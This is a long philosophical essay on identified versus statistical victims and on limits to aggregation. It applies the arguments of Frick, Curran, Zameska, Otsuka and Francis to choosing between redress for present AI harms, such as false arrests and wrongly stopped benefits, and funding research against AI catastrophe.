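In AI policy, Frick's argument would favour helping a patient whose insurer, relying on a faulty estimate, is about to stop paying for care she needs over making a tiny cut in everyone's risk of catastrophe. He allows that other reasons can outweigh a person's claim. The philosopher Emma Curran has applied reasoning like Frick's to AI security research. Frick's argument does not help a legislator choose between two preventive bills, since neither would rescue a known person.

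Richards and colleagues mention research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, which would be useful now and might also make a later catastrophe less likely. Early AIDS treatment is similar, since it helps patients and makes them less infectious. Frick argues that early treatment doesn't remove the choice between patients and people at risk. A shared AI research programme wouldn't remove the equivalent choice either, since a government would still have to decide where to spend the rest of its money.

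Frick's reasoning also permits some uses of AI that its critics might oppose. Suppose a diagnostic tool cuts each patient's risk of dying from a missed tumour from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, though it misses a few tumours that a doctor would have found. Before the scan, every patient has reason to want the tool. If it then misses one patient's tumour, we can give her the same answer we would have given Ann. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes the related argument that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation, and most identified victims of AI want redress. Frick's followers could still support Robert Williams, since arresting people on a weak match was never in Detroiters' interest, but they would have much less to offer somebody injured by a careful and beneficial system.

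### Spreading the danger

Norman Daniels considers whether people who favor identified victims are really responding to how concentrated the danger is. Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a drug. One patient is certain to die unless she gets all ten, and ten other patients each have a 10 percent chance of dying unless they get one dose each. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Many people would give the drug to the first patient because they think it is worse for one person to bear the whole danger than for ten people to share it. They would probably think so even if they knew her only by a bed number. Daniels thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much weight the concentration of danger deserves, so a society needs a fair procedure for deciding.

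Steuwer recounts a wartime story that tests how far people will take this preference, though the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who told it, could not vouch for its truth. On an Allied air base in the Pacific, only one pilot in four survived his missions. If the planes carried more bombs and less fuel, half the pilots, chosen by lot, could do all the work, but they could not return. The plan would reduce deaths from 75 in every 100 pilots to 50, doubling each pilot's chance of survival before the draw. The base rejected it because the pilots who drew the wrong lot would fly to certain death.

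Nir Eyal doubts that concentrated risk matters in itself. He suggests that the pilots' case repels us because their own commanders would be killing them. Steuwer replies that he would feel the same if a saboteur had emptied the tanks and the commanders only had to decide whether to call the planes back. Eyal also defends the reasoning attributed to Churchill in a now-discredited story, in which he knew German bombers would attack Coventry and let them do it to avoid revealing British intelligence. People who believed the story thought it a grave accusation. But if keeping the secret had saved more lives elsewhere, as the story assumed, protecting Coventry would have meant more deaths overall. Eyal is right to make anyone who objects to concentrated risk confront those extra deaths, which in the pilots' case were 25 in every hundred pilots.

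An aversion to concentrated risk is a reason to consider how AI errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose one face-recognition system would cause 100 false arrests spread across a city of a million, and another would cause 80, all in a neighbourhood of 1,000 people. The second system causes fewer false arrests but gives each person in the neighbourhood an 8 percent chance of one. It is reasonable to prefer the first, even though we can't name a future victim of either. The same aversion gives less support to putting known victims ahead of a possible catastrophe. Spreading a risk helps only if each person's share is small, and a catastrophe that kills everyone exposes each person to the full probability that it happens. If that probability were 8 percent, a typical citizen would face the same chance of death as the people in the neighbourhood face of false arrest.

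### Rescue and solidarity

In 1986, the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named the impulse to save people in immediate danger the Rule of Rescue. Economists had begun to compare medical treatments by how much good they did for the money, and an expensive machine that kept a few patients alive could rank poorly. Jonsen argued that people find it intolerable to stand by while an identifiable person they could save dies, even when the treatment ranks poorly.

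That feeling is strong, but its strength doesn't show that it is justified. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, observe that favouring people at known high risk leads us to allocate resources reactively, and so to put treatment before prevention. A mining company that spends so much on rescues that it can't afford to prop up its tunnels will have more miners to rescue.

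Marcel Verweij, in a chapter of the same volume, tries to justify the rule by appealing to solidarity. He doesn't think comparing individuals' claims can justify it, because unidentified people have claims too. But he argues that when members of a group go to great lengths for a colleague in danger, they show one another that they will not abandon anyone, and this has a value that a count of lives leaves out. Jecker and colleagues find a related idea in sub-Saharan African ethics, where membership of a community can give each person such worth that it is wrong to sacrifice one to help many. They think this idea permits some partiality towards people living now, and suggest that solidarity among the living may also strengthen solidarity between generations.

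However, solidarity also extends to people we can't identify. The miner who will die when a tunnel collapses next year belongs to the group too, and colleagues who neglect the tunnel have abandoned him, though less visibly. An AI catastrophe would endanger every member of every group, so anyone who takes solidarity seriously has a reason to prevent it. Verweij's idea gives us a reason not to walk away from somebody in front of us, but it is less useful for dividing up a national budget.

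On this narrower reading, the rule still applies to Jalil Richardson while he was in jail, the Australians who were still paying off Robodebts, and a nursing-home patient about to lose her coverage. Such rescues are often cheap, so a government could usually follow the rule and still pay for prevention. The rule doesn't apply to Robert Williams, who is already out of danger.

### The gun and the box

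Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers contractualists another reason to favour identified people. In Zameska's example, you must choose between two actions. In Gun, you point a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at a person and pull the trigger once. In Box, you press a button that destroys a closed box, and there is a one-in-six chance that somebody is inside. Zameska argues that contractualists should destroy the box, even though both actions have a one-in-six chance of killing someone and there seems to be no reason to prefer either.

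His reason is that contractualists want to be able to justify their actions to actual people. Often they don't know whom an act will affect, so they imagine the objections that someone in a certain position, or *standpoint*, could make. A standpoint that nobody occupies has no moral weight, since there is no one to whom we owe a justification. In Gun the standpoint is *definite*, because we are sure someone is facing the gun, even if we don't know whether he will die. In Box it is *indefinite*, because there may be nobody there.

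Zameska then considers each possibility. If the box is full, a person on each side can object "I will die", and either choice is justifiable. If the box is empty and you destroy it, you harm no one. But if the box is empty and you fire the gun, you endanger a real person without protecting anyone, and you cannot justify that to him. Destroying the box is therefore sometimes better and never worse. Zameska calls the danger of acting on the objections of someone who doesn't exist *justificatory risk*, as distinct from *outcome risk*, the ordinary danger that things will turn out badly. If you tossed a coin to decide, you would fire the gun when the box was empty in five cases out of twelve.

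The distinction doesn't depend on whether the victim's fate is already settled. Zameska imagines a person facing a gun that a truly random quantum device will either fire or not fire after you have chosen. If he dies, he is luckless, yet Zameska gives him the same priority over the box because he certainly exists.

But if there is a one-in-six chance that the box holds a hundred people, Zameska's reasoning still seems to require destroying it, even though that means about 17 expected deaths, compared with one-sixth of a death from the gun. He agrees that this looks extremely implausible. He replies that he set out to refute a principle about cases with *equal* expected deaths, and these are not equal. He blames the result on the contractualists' refusal to add up claims, which causes similar problems in cases without risk. He notes that contractualists have proposed remedies for those problems,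 such as tie-breakers and weighted lotteries. He also admits that a reader who can't accept the result may treat his argument as an objection to contractualism. This is a fair defence of his logic, but few people would want a government to follow the advice.

One of Zameska's steps is open to doubt even when the box can hold only one person. He says that if the box is full, either choice is justifiable. But the person inside a full box is certain to die if you destroy it, while the person facing the gun has a five in six chance of living. Anyone who knew that the box was full would fire the gun. Zameska can treat the two objections as equal only because the version of ex post contractualism he uses counts the whole of a possible harm and ignores its probability. If probability counts, destroying a full box is much worse than firing the gun, so destroying the box can be the worse choice.

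Even if we accept the argument, it doesn't favour identified people as such. Zameska says that identification matters only as a sign that somebody really exists, so seeing a person's face on television doesn't in itself strengthen her claim. If we are sure that some unknown person will die, a real person occupies that standpoint too, and the named person has no priority over him.

This limits how far the argument supports priority for present victims of AI. Zameska compares statistical victims to the person who may or may not be in the box. The comparison suits miners whom nobody has hired yet, but everyone alive today certainly exists, and an AI catastrophe would threaten them much as the gun threatens the person in front of it. One could reply that nobody may occupy the standpoint of "whoever dies in the catastrophe", but the same is true of "whoever the bullet kills", so the person in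 Gun would lose his priority too. Zameska also says he would rather impose a large risk on one person who may not exist than a small risk on many people who do. His argument could give a patient who has lost her cover priority over somebody who may never be born, but not over her neighbours, who face the catastrophe with her.

### When the harm is already settled

Most of these arguments treat an identified victim as someone we can point to. In Otsuka's Dust case, a Californian's genes doom her, and the only reason we can't point to her is that we don't know who she is. Otsuka therefore thinks the Californian has a full claim.

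Frick disagrees, at least where finding out who the person is would be impossible or too expensive. He would treat such a case as one in which everybody has a small claim. Steuwer answers by imagining how the president might justify the decision afterwards. The president could address a woman in Santa Barbara by name, or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", whoever that is. Steuwer thinks these justifications are equally good, since each is meant for one particular person and the name adds nothing of moral importance. If a random wheel determined who died, there would be no particular person to address at the time of the decision.

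Ignorance can also hide a conflict between people. In another of Steuwer's examples, a doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, with different diseases. She doesn't know who has which disease, and must give both the same treatment. She knows that her choice will help one and harm the other. But judged by their prospects, Deborah and Eric have identical interests, so she might tell herself that she is choosing what is best for each.

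Many AI systems put officials in the doctor's position. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 200,000 people and uses a classifier, a program that sorts their records and stops payments to those it marks as fraudulent. Tests show that it will mark 2,000 people in its next run, 400 of them honest. As far as the officials know, each recipient has a one-in-500 chance of losing her income unfairly. But if the program and the records are already in place, they already determine which 400 honest people will lose their payments. These may be, for example, people whose employers report wages late.

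For Otsuka and Steuwer, each of the 400 has as strong a claim as a claimant whose name is in the newspapers. Frick's view has nearly the same result here, because identifying these people is not expensive. The officials can run the program without stopping any payments and then read the 2,000 files. If they don't, not knowing who would suffer is hardly an excuse. So none of the three gives the claimant in the newspapers priority, and all have reason to want the agency to check the files before it acts and to search for people whom earlier runs have already harmed, as the Detroit police had to do with their old cases.

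Someone who will apply for benefits next year, by contrast, has no record yet, and whether the program will misjudge her may depend on events that could still go either way. If so, Steuwer would call her luckless, and he thinks a person's complaint is weaker if she had a real chance of escaping harm. He adds that the person killed by the wheel would not have been allowed to save herself from a one-in-forty-million risk if that meant Bob Johnson lost his leg, so she can't complain that the government didn't do it for her.

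This distinction makes the strength of a claim depend on how a machine works. Steuwer accepts this for vaccines, where he thinks it matters whether deaths come from random mutations or from genes that people already carry. The result is odder for software. Suppose the agency replaces its classifier with a language model that chooses its words partly at random. Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting number. If a technician set that number last week, the errors are already settled and the victims are doomed. If the computer instead takes the number from electrical noise at the moment of decision, the victims may only be luckless. It is hard to believe that the people wrongly cut off have weaker claims in the second case.

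Rüger's more basic objection is that chance of this kind may not exist. If everything that happens is already settled, every eventual victim is doomed, including the victims of any AI catastrophe. All of us would then have a full claim to be spared a catastrophe if one is going to happen, and no claim if it isn't. A government can't tell whether it will happen, so it would have to weigh our claims by how likely it thinks the catastrophe is.

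## Curran's choice between ten patients and AI security research

A government that weighs people's claims by the probability of a catastrophe will often have to compare a vast number of slight claims with a few strong ones. Curran (2025) gives an example in *Longtermism and aggregation*. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay to treat ten patients who have no other options or give the money to AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it. Everyone in a country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by an AI catastrophe during their lifetime, and Arthur's gift to the research would halve that risk.

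Without the gift there are 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100 expected deaths, and with it there are 50. The research prevents 50 expected deaths and the treatment prevents ten, so anyone who aggregates without limit will want Arthur to fund the research. Curran argues that anyone who limits aggregation should think it wrong for him not to treat the patients. She says this holds for both contractualists and partial aggregationists, whether they judge ex ante or ex post.

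She argues against *longtermism*, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. Two of its defenders, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, estimate the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, which they call very conservative. With so many people, even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous expected good.

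Curran doesn't dispute the sum, but she denies that it settles what we ought to do. In her version of Scanlon's World Cup case, a bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make the passengers late. Curran accepts that with enough passengers it might be better overall to let the train run on, but she thinks the bystander must still stop it. Nobody would suffer the sum of all the delays, since each passenger is only a little late, and it would be disrespectful to the man to weigh other people's lateness against his life. Curran applies both reasons to Arthur's choice.

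### Ten minutes of life

The research removes half of the risk, so judged ex ante, each of the 100 million people has a claim to a one-in-two-million reduction in their risk of death. (Curran once describes it as a claim against a one-in-a-million risk, but she defines a claim by the difference a measure makes, so only the half removed should count.) For somebody with forty years left to live, that reduction is worth about ten and a half minutes of life. Each patient stands to lose nearly all the life he has left. If we compare people one at a time, as Frick does, every patient's claim is stronger than any citizen's, and Arthur must treat the patients.

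Partial aggregation might seem to help the citizens, but it needs a test for which claims are serious enough to count beside a larger one. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) proposes adding up only these *relevant* claims, and his *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) explains how to recognise them. We imagine ourselves in a person's place, with as much concern for ourselves as morality allows, and ask whether we would put our own claim ahead of the strongest claim on the other side. Somebody about to become paraplegic may spend his money on preventing that, even if the same money would save a stranger's life. Saving the stranger would be admirable but not required. Claims against paraplegia are therefore relevant to a claim against death, and enough of them can outweigh it. No one may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so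 headaches never count against a death.

Many people seem to agree. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Sixty-four percent said that some number of paraplegias should take priority over one death but that no number of headaches should. Another 31 percent would save the one life in both cases. As he says, we can learn little about the general public from such a sample.

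Curran turns Voorhoeve's idea into what she calls the sacrifice test. Suppose you could save someone from a great harm by suffering a smaller one yourself. A claim against the smaller harm is relevant to a claim against the greater one only if you would be allowed to refuse. Voorhoeve considers only choices with certain results, so Curran adds a case involving risk. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is there to help, and she will probably die if he does nothing. Visibility is poor, and if he crosses there is a very small chance that a vehicle will hit and kill him. Most people would say that Harry must cross. If so, he may not refuse to take a tiny risk of death to save someone from a large one, and a claim against the tiny risk is not relevant to a claim against the large one. Curran concludes that the 100 million claims are as irrelevant to the patients'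 claims as claims against headaches are to claims against death, so Arthur is not allowed to add them up at all.

The citizens' risk is a kind we ignore in daily life. Francis cites an estimate of about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, so the research would spare each citizen about the risk of five such trips. Some people have told Curran that they would feel differently if they had to enter a low-risk death lottery to save the child. She replies that our reactions to everyday risks are a better guide than our reactions to abstract ones, especially for a theory we mean to apply.

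But the test considers one rescuer at a time, while the research protects a whole country. Suppose ten choking children will live only if all 100 million citizens cross a dangerous road, each at a five-in-ten-million risk of death. No citizen, taken alone, seems to have a good excuse for refusing to cross. Yet if they all cross, vehicles will kill about fifty of them for the sake of ten children. Someone who judges only by individual prospects has to accept this. Anyone who finds it hard to accept has a reason to judge Arthur's choice ex post, by how many people would end up dead.

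### Fifty deaths or none

An earlier version of the paper, Curran (2022), *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, uses a variation on Daniels's hospital case to explain how to count claims ex post. Bernard will die unless he gets five doses of a drug, and five other people need one dose each to protect them from the same disease. If it is certain that exactly one of the five would catch it without a dose, that person's claim counts as fully as Bernard's.

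If each of the five instead ran an independent one-in-five risk, anywhere from none to all of them could die. We would then count the first death at 67 percent, the chance that at least one person dies, the second at 26 percent, the third at 6 percent, and the last two at less than 1 percent each. The five discounted claims add up to one death, the expected number.

Now suppose that each citizen runs a separate risk from some dangerous AI system. Among 100 million people, about a hundred would die without Arthur's gift and about fifty with it. The claims need slightly different discounts, but Curran rounds them off to fifty claims against death, which compete with the ten patients' claims. A partial aggregationist can add up the fifty because claims against death are relevant to one another. Even contractualists who never add claims have proposed ways to justify saving the greater number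 when everyone stands to lose the same thing. So Arthur should fund the research, and he can tell the ten patients that he let them die because about fifty other people would otherwise have died.

Because a catastrophe is a correlated risk, the gift will prevent either 100 million deaths, with a probability of five in ten million, or none. Arthur can therefore be 99.99995 percent sure that it will save nobody. There are now 100 million possible deaths to consider, and each claim is discounted by 99.99995 percent.

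The result depends on the order of the arithmetic. If we add up the 100 million claims and then discount the total, we get the equivalent of fifty deaths, as before. If we discount each claim first and then compare it with a patient's, it is negligible. Curran thinks that only someone who already accepts unlimited aggregation may add first, for the reasons she gave about the train. Arthur does not expect anybody to suffer the harm that the total represents, and he cannot justify himself to the ten as he could when the risks were separate. It would be false to tell them that he expected to save fifty people. The claims also fail the sacrifice test, since it would be wrong to let someone die to avoid a five-in-ten-million chance of dying oneself.

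A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of the 2022 version, asked why possible deaths should create ex post claims at all, since in the end either everyone dies or no one does. The reader suggested that perhaps you have such a complaint only if something bad actually happens to you. The reply was that we would then have to wait for the outcome before we knew what to do. The ex post view that Curran discusses is therefore applied before the outcome is known, which is why it gives the victims of a correlated risk no more weight than the ex ante view does, as in Ruth's case.

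Curran is right that "fifty expected deaths" doesn't mean that we expect fifty deaths. She infers that expected numbers matter only so far as they tell us what will probably happen, and hence what we could say to the people we don't help. This inference is harder to accept, because Arthur can truthfully tell the ten patients that there was a small chance of preventing 100 million deaths and that he thought it worth taking. The patients might find that a poor reason, but it isn't obviously disrespectful to them. Francis, who thinks such claims should win if there are enough of them, denies that it is disrespectful.

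### A higher starting risk, and a new flight path

Arthur's country faces a very small risk, whereas many people who work on AI safety think the real risk from AI is much larger. Curran replies that this doesn't matter, because the strength of a claim depends on how much we can reduce a risk, not on how large the risk is. She argues that we have so little control over the far future that we could reduce even a large risk by only a tiny amount. She allows some exceptions. Money left in a trust, for instance, might benefit future people quite reliably. And if future people are going to be very badly off, their claims may deserve extra weight, as on Voorhoeve's view that a claim is stronger the worse off the person would otherwise be.

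Her reply fits the far future better than it fits Arthur's gift, which removes half of the risk that 100 million living people face. The reduction is tiny only because the risk was already tiny. A gift that halved a 10 percent risk would give everyone a claim against a one-in-twenty chance of death, and Harry would surely be allowed to stay on his side of a road that dangerous. Curran has to say that nobody could halve a 10 percent risk. That may be true of one philanthropist, but it is a claim about AI research, and her general point about the far future does not establish it. If the decisive developments in AI come this decade, as the experts Häggström cites believe, we are not trying to steer events a thousand years away. The argument from correlated risk would still apply, but its strength would depend on the size of the reduction.

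The other objection, which Curran credits to the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk, is that perhaps we should ask whether a claim is relevant before discounting it. A death in an AI catastrophe is as bad as any other death, so all 100 million claims would be relevant. We could then discount them and add them up to get the fifty deaths.

Curran answers with the example of an airline that wants to fly over a remote island where one person lives. The new route would save a great many passengers time, at a minute risk that a plane will fall on the islander. Surely the airline may use it. But if we decide whether the passengers' claims are relevant before we discount the islander's death by its improbability, we must compare their convenience with a death, and convenience is never relevant to a death. The islander could then veto the route however small her risk, and by the same reasoning we could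 hardly ever expose anyone to danger for the sake of a lesser benefit.

This shows that a tiny risk of death must not exclude from consideration the lesser claims it competes with. It doesn't follow that a stronger claim must exclude a tiny risk. The islander's risk would have to exclude lesser claims to stop the flights, but the citizens' risks count as long as stronger claims don't exclude them. Francis builds his own view on this difference. Curran's example therefore refutes one simple rule about the order of the steps, but other rules remain possible.

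### The volcano

If Arthur must ignore the catastrophe, it seems that a government must also ignore an unlikely volcanic eruption that could destroy a city. In a companion chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would make the city safe, but it would use up the money needed to save Donald, who is fatally ill. The expected number of deaths in the city is 5,000. Because the residents would either all die or all survive, a contractualist has to save Donald, on either view of risk. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept and that a theory with this result would be of little practical use.

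Curran offers contractualists two ways out. One is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of a single project. Any one project will probably save nobody, but a government that protects many places against floods, earthquakes and eruptions can be fairly sure of saving some people, and their claims can justify the spending. On the figures for the volcano, it would take about 1,400 such projects, each against a separate risk, to have a better than even chance of averting at least one disaster. It would take about 1.4 million gifts like Arthur's. Curran thinks this means that AI research can't be defended in the same way.

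She also sees weaknesses in the idea. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a contractualist who compares claims singly would have to rank it below preventing one certain death. (A partial aggregationist could approve it, since a claim discounted by only 30 percent remains relevant.) A programme could also include useless projects, provided that it still saved people as a whole and the extra burden didn't fall on too many others. The idea would let a government add AI security research to its disaster programme, even at the expense of ten patients, because the whole programme would have more claims behind it than the patients have. Whether Arthur's gift is permissible would then depend on which budget it came from.

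Her other solution depends on why the chance of saving lives is small. Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work. They seldom save anyone in a given year only because disasters are rare, and over a long enough period we can expect them to save people. By contrast, Curran says, our chance of preventing a far-future catastrophe is small because we don't know how to do it, and it does not grow as we look further ahead. This distinction is sensible, but on her own figures Arthur's research belongs with the volcano project. It would halve the danger, so the gift is unlikely to save anyone because the catastrophe is rare.

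Curran does not insist that Arthur should treat the patients. She says that her argument "pulls in two distinct directions". Those who are sure that aggregation has limits can take it as a reason to doubt longtermism, and others can take it as a reason to doubt those limits. It also seems to her that a plausible moral theory should forbid us to let the train run over the man and allow us to guard against catastrophes, but she suggests that there may be no consistent theory that does both.

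### Illness, arrest and a lost benefit

The argument covers only what we owe to other people out of *beneficence*, the duty to do good. The 100 million may also want the research for their own sake. If they value safety at the earlier rate of $5 million per statistical life, cutting each person's risk by five in ten million is worth $2.50 to that person, or $250 million to the country. Nothing in Curran's paper suggests they would be wrong to tax themselves to pay for the research. Curran also sets aside the *non-identity problem*, which is that our choices affect which people will be born, so those people can hardly complain that we made them worse off. She assumes that future people have claims just as we do, but argues that these claims are usually very weak.

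Her case also puts lives on both sides, and few of the people whom AI systems have already harmed were about to die. Suppose that Arthur's ten are healthy, but that each will spend six months in jail after a false face match unless he pays an investigator to clear them. Saving the ten patients would have prevented ten deaths and allowed fifty expected deaths, whereas clearing these ten would prevent a total of five years in jail. If we judge ex ante, though, the verdict is probably the same. A person who refused to take the risk of five car trips to spare a stranger six months of wrongful imprisonment would seem to be acting badly, so the citizens' claims still fail the sacrifice test.

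Next, suppose that each of the ten is about to lose $500 in benefits because of a software error. Most of us would think it mean to refuse to give up $2.50 to save a stranger from losing $500, and some would think it wrong. If it is wrong, the 100 million claims are irrelevant even here, and Arthur should save $5,000 in benefits before doing something worth $250 million to the people it protects. Hardly anyone could believe that. If the loss would leave the ten homeless, their claims would be far stronger. Francis similarly objects that the ex ante view would have us save a man's left hand rather than a trillion people chosen at random from a quintillion.

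Ex post, the answer again depends on how the deaths would be distributed. If the risks are independent, about fifty people will die without the research, and their deaths outweigh ten people losing their benefits or even going to jail. If the risks are correlated, each citizen's claim is again only five ten-millionths of a life, and Arthur should again pay the investigator. The smaller the harm to the identified people, the harder it is to believe that the choice should depend on whether the risks are correlated.

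Voorhoeve restricts his account to harms that arise naturally, which excludes false arrest. But the claim to redress for a false arrest is against the police, so it does not add to what Arthur owes the ten.

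## The case for counting statistical lives equally

We measured each citizen's claim by her tiny chance of death, so Arthur had to save ten people from losing $500 before halving the risk to a whole country. Other philosophers measure a claim by what a person loses if she dies. Suppose a faulty medical device will kill fifty patients next year, and nobody can yet say which. Each of them will lose the rest of her life, as Ruth will if the government doesn't help her. Knowing their names wouldn't make any of the deaths worse. If Ruth's loss gives us a reason to save her, we have the same reason to save each of the fifty.

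Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, retells a case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz that uses this thought against the ex ante view. You are in a village just after a war, and a nearby field contains one unexploded mine. A hundred labourers are about to till the field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. Only you can work the mine detector, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The explosion would harm the labourer ten times as much as the pneumonia would harm you. Each labourer, however, has only a 1 percent chance of being the victim, so his expected harm is a tenth of yours. If we compare prospects one person at a time, you have the strongest objection and may stay inside.

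Reibetanz thinks you should go out, because somebody will be injured and it doesn't matter who. It is hard to disagree. If a neighbour told you that the victim would be a man called Tom, you would have to go out, but Tom stood to lose just as much before you heard his name.

In both of these cases, someone is certain to be harmed, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. To include it, we need an argument that also covers cases where there is only a risk of harm.

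### A rule that anyone might need

Suppose the government sets its budget before Ruth falls ill. Each year one person in a million gets her disease, and nobody knows who will be next. The government can commit to paying for the treatment whenever somebody needs it, or spend the same money on removing a hazard that kills five people in a million. Paying for treatment lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in a million, and removing the hazard lowers it by five in a million. At that point every resident, including Ruth, has reason to prefer removing the hazard.

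This argument doesn't add up different people's claims, because each person, considered separately, has better prospects under the prevention rule. It applies Frick's reasoning about Ann and the vaccines at an earlier date, when that reasoning favours prevention over rescue. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, defends the general principle that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody. He argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that dealing with a group may consist of many such dealings with individuals.

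This argument also applies whether or not the risk is correlated. A resident whose chance of dying falls by five in a million has the same reason to welcome the reduction even if the hazard would have killed everybody at once. Francis credits Michael Otsuka with suggesting that a government could defend protecting the New Yorkers in this way, even if it refused to add up claims and the protection would probably save nobody. Covering correlated risks is an important advantage because Curran's objection to AI security research depended on correlation.

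The argument fails, though, when some people already know that they are not at risk. Suppose the hazard is a solvent that threatens only the 10,000 people who work with it. The other 990,000 gain nothing from prevention and give up a one-in-a-million chance of needing the treatment and getting it. Each solvent worker's risk of death falls by 500 in a million. The expected deaths are still five against one, but the prevention rule no longer gives everyone better prospects, so we have to compare the workers' claims with other people's after all. (Here the workers also have the stronger individual claims.)

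People often have little to gain from rules against present AI harms. Someone who lives where the police don't use face recognition gains little from a rule against carelessly matching faces, and a patient rich enough to pay for her own nursing gains little from a rule about insurers' software. Hardly anyone can claim to be safe from extinction, although a 95-year-old has little to fear from a catastrophe twenty years away.

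A different difficulty arises when people already know they are victims. Ruth is now ill, and if the government never announced such a rule, she can object that it is asking her to die for a bargain she didn't make. Even a rule that everyone would have welcomed in advance may be wrong. Suikkanen discusses Scanlon's example of choosing a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments against their will. If the knowledge gained were valuable enough, the rule would improve everybody's prospects. Frick rules out such experiments by requiring that each voluntary step in carrying out a rule be justifiable to each person at the time we take it. Strapping down an unwilling subject fails this test. On Frick's view, refusing to treat Ruth may well fail it too, since she has the strongest claim at that point.

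The two refusals differ because the experimenter uses one person's body for the benefit of others, while an official with a limited budget must leave somebody unprotected whatever he does. Still, the argument from a general rule is more convincing when a government is drawing up its budget than when somebody is already dying. Walen (2020) draws a similar distinction in *Risks and weak aggregation*. He thinks we should judge by prospects only where everyone's claims favor the same choice when we act, because those who might later object have a duty to waive their claims for the sake of others. Ruth's claim and the million's claims favor opposite choices.

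### One Californian and eight hundred New Yorkers

Francis therefore tests the ex ante view on cases where the conflict has already arisen. In one case, a lottery will pick 800 of New York's eight million people at random to die. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise be killed. Each New Yorker has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, which ex ante theorists usually treat as too small to count against certain death, so they must save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis thinks this conclusion is plainly false. He allows that the fact that Ted is doomed may carry some moral weight, but not enough to justify saving one life instead of 800.

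His more extreme case shows that the problem also arises when the identified victim would not die. The choice is between saving Ted's left hand and saving the lives of a trillion people drawn from a quintillion. Each of the quintillion has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, about the risk of ten car trips on the estimate he uses. Most of us would think badly of somebody who let a stranger lose a hand to avoid the risk of ten car trips. An ex ante theorist who reasons from what one person may refuse to do for another therefore has to save the hand and let the trillion die.

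Francis reports two replies from Steuwer, who defends the ex ante verdict when the lottery is truly random. The first is that preferring many statistical lives to a few identified ones, together with some other plausible judgements, makes our preferences cyclic. Francis answers that partial aggregation already makes them cyclic in cases without risk. The second is that we beg the question if we describe saving Ted as letting 800 people die, since we could equally describe it as leaving eight million people with a small risk. But both descriptions are true, and Francis sees no reason to ignore the one that includes the deaths.

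### Frick's second kind of reason

Frick accepts that cases like these are a problem for him. In an example that Rüger discusses, Jones is trapped in a mine, and the money needed to rescue him could instead pay for safety work that cuts the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners. This work would prevent two deaths on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a claim. With 1,000 other miners, the work would prevent about twenty deaths, and Frick agrees that if there are enough other miners, we should let Jones die.

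Frick explains this by saying that claims are only one part of morality. They give us what he calls reasons of equity, which generally favour identified people. We also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and these can outweigh reasons of equity. On this *pluralist* view, although Ted has the strongest claim, we should save the 800 New Yorkers because the loss of wellbeing would be enormous if we didn't. Arthur could likewise fund AI research if the expected loss of life were great enough, but Frick doesn't say how great it would have to be.

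The philosopher Seth Lazar points out that we can't simply add up these reasons of wellbeing. If we could, enough headaches would outweigh a death, a result that contractualists and partial aggregationists want to avoid. Frick accepts that his reasons of wellbeing must let many deaths outweigh one without letting headaches do so.

Francis replies that if Frick could work out such an account of wellbeing, he would have a complete theory of partial aggregation for risky choices. It would give the right answer for the New Yorkers without reasons of equity, so it is unclear why he should keep those reasons. One answer is that they explain why Jones should come before two other miners but not before twenty, but this will persuade only people who already think Jones should come before the two. In any case, Frick has not yet given the account of wellbeing on which his view mostly depends.

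Rüger adds that Frick's opponents could make the same argument. When ex post contractualism gives an implausible result, its defenders can also say that the loss of wellbeing would be too great. He suspects that a theory adds little to outside principles if its defenders invoke them whenever it gives the wrong result.

### Counting by who ends up dead

Ex post theorists can reach the right answer about Ted without a second kind of reason. In *Risking Life and Limb*, his chapter in the 2015 volume *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, Otsuka argues that we should discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, rather than the chance that any particular person will. Since 800 New Yorkers are sure to die, their claims count in full. Otsuka concludes that not knowing who the victims are does not in itself weaken the case for preventing the greater harm. Even if we also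 don't know how many there will be, he would prevent the greatest expected harm rather than favor identified victims. This suggests that he would protect people from an unlikely catastrophe, though Francis says only that Otsuka might, because none of the cases he discusses involve only a small chance that anyone will be harmed.

The ex post view has trouble with vaccines that carry a small risk of death. In Francis's example, we can vaccinate 100 million children against a serious disease that doesn't kill, but the vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Parents who cared only about their own child would accept the vaccine if the disease were bad enough, but about a hundred children will die. An ex post contractualist who compares the worst outcomes for individuals must withhold it, because a death is worse than the disease. Other critics object on the same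 grounds that the ex post view would rule out aviation and bridge building, which also kill a few people while benefiting many. Scanlon, who originally took the ex post view, has since moved to the ex ante one.

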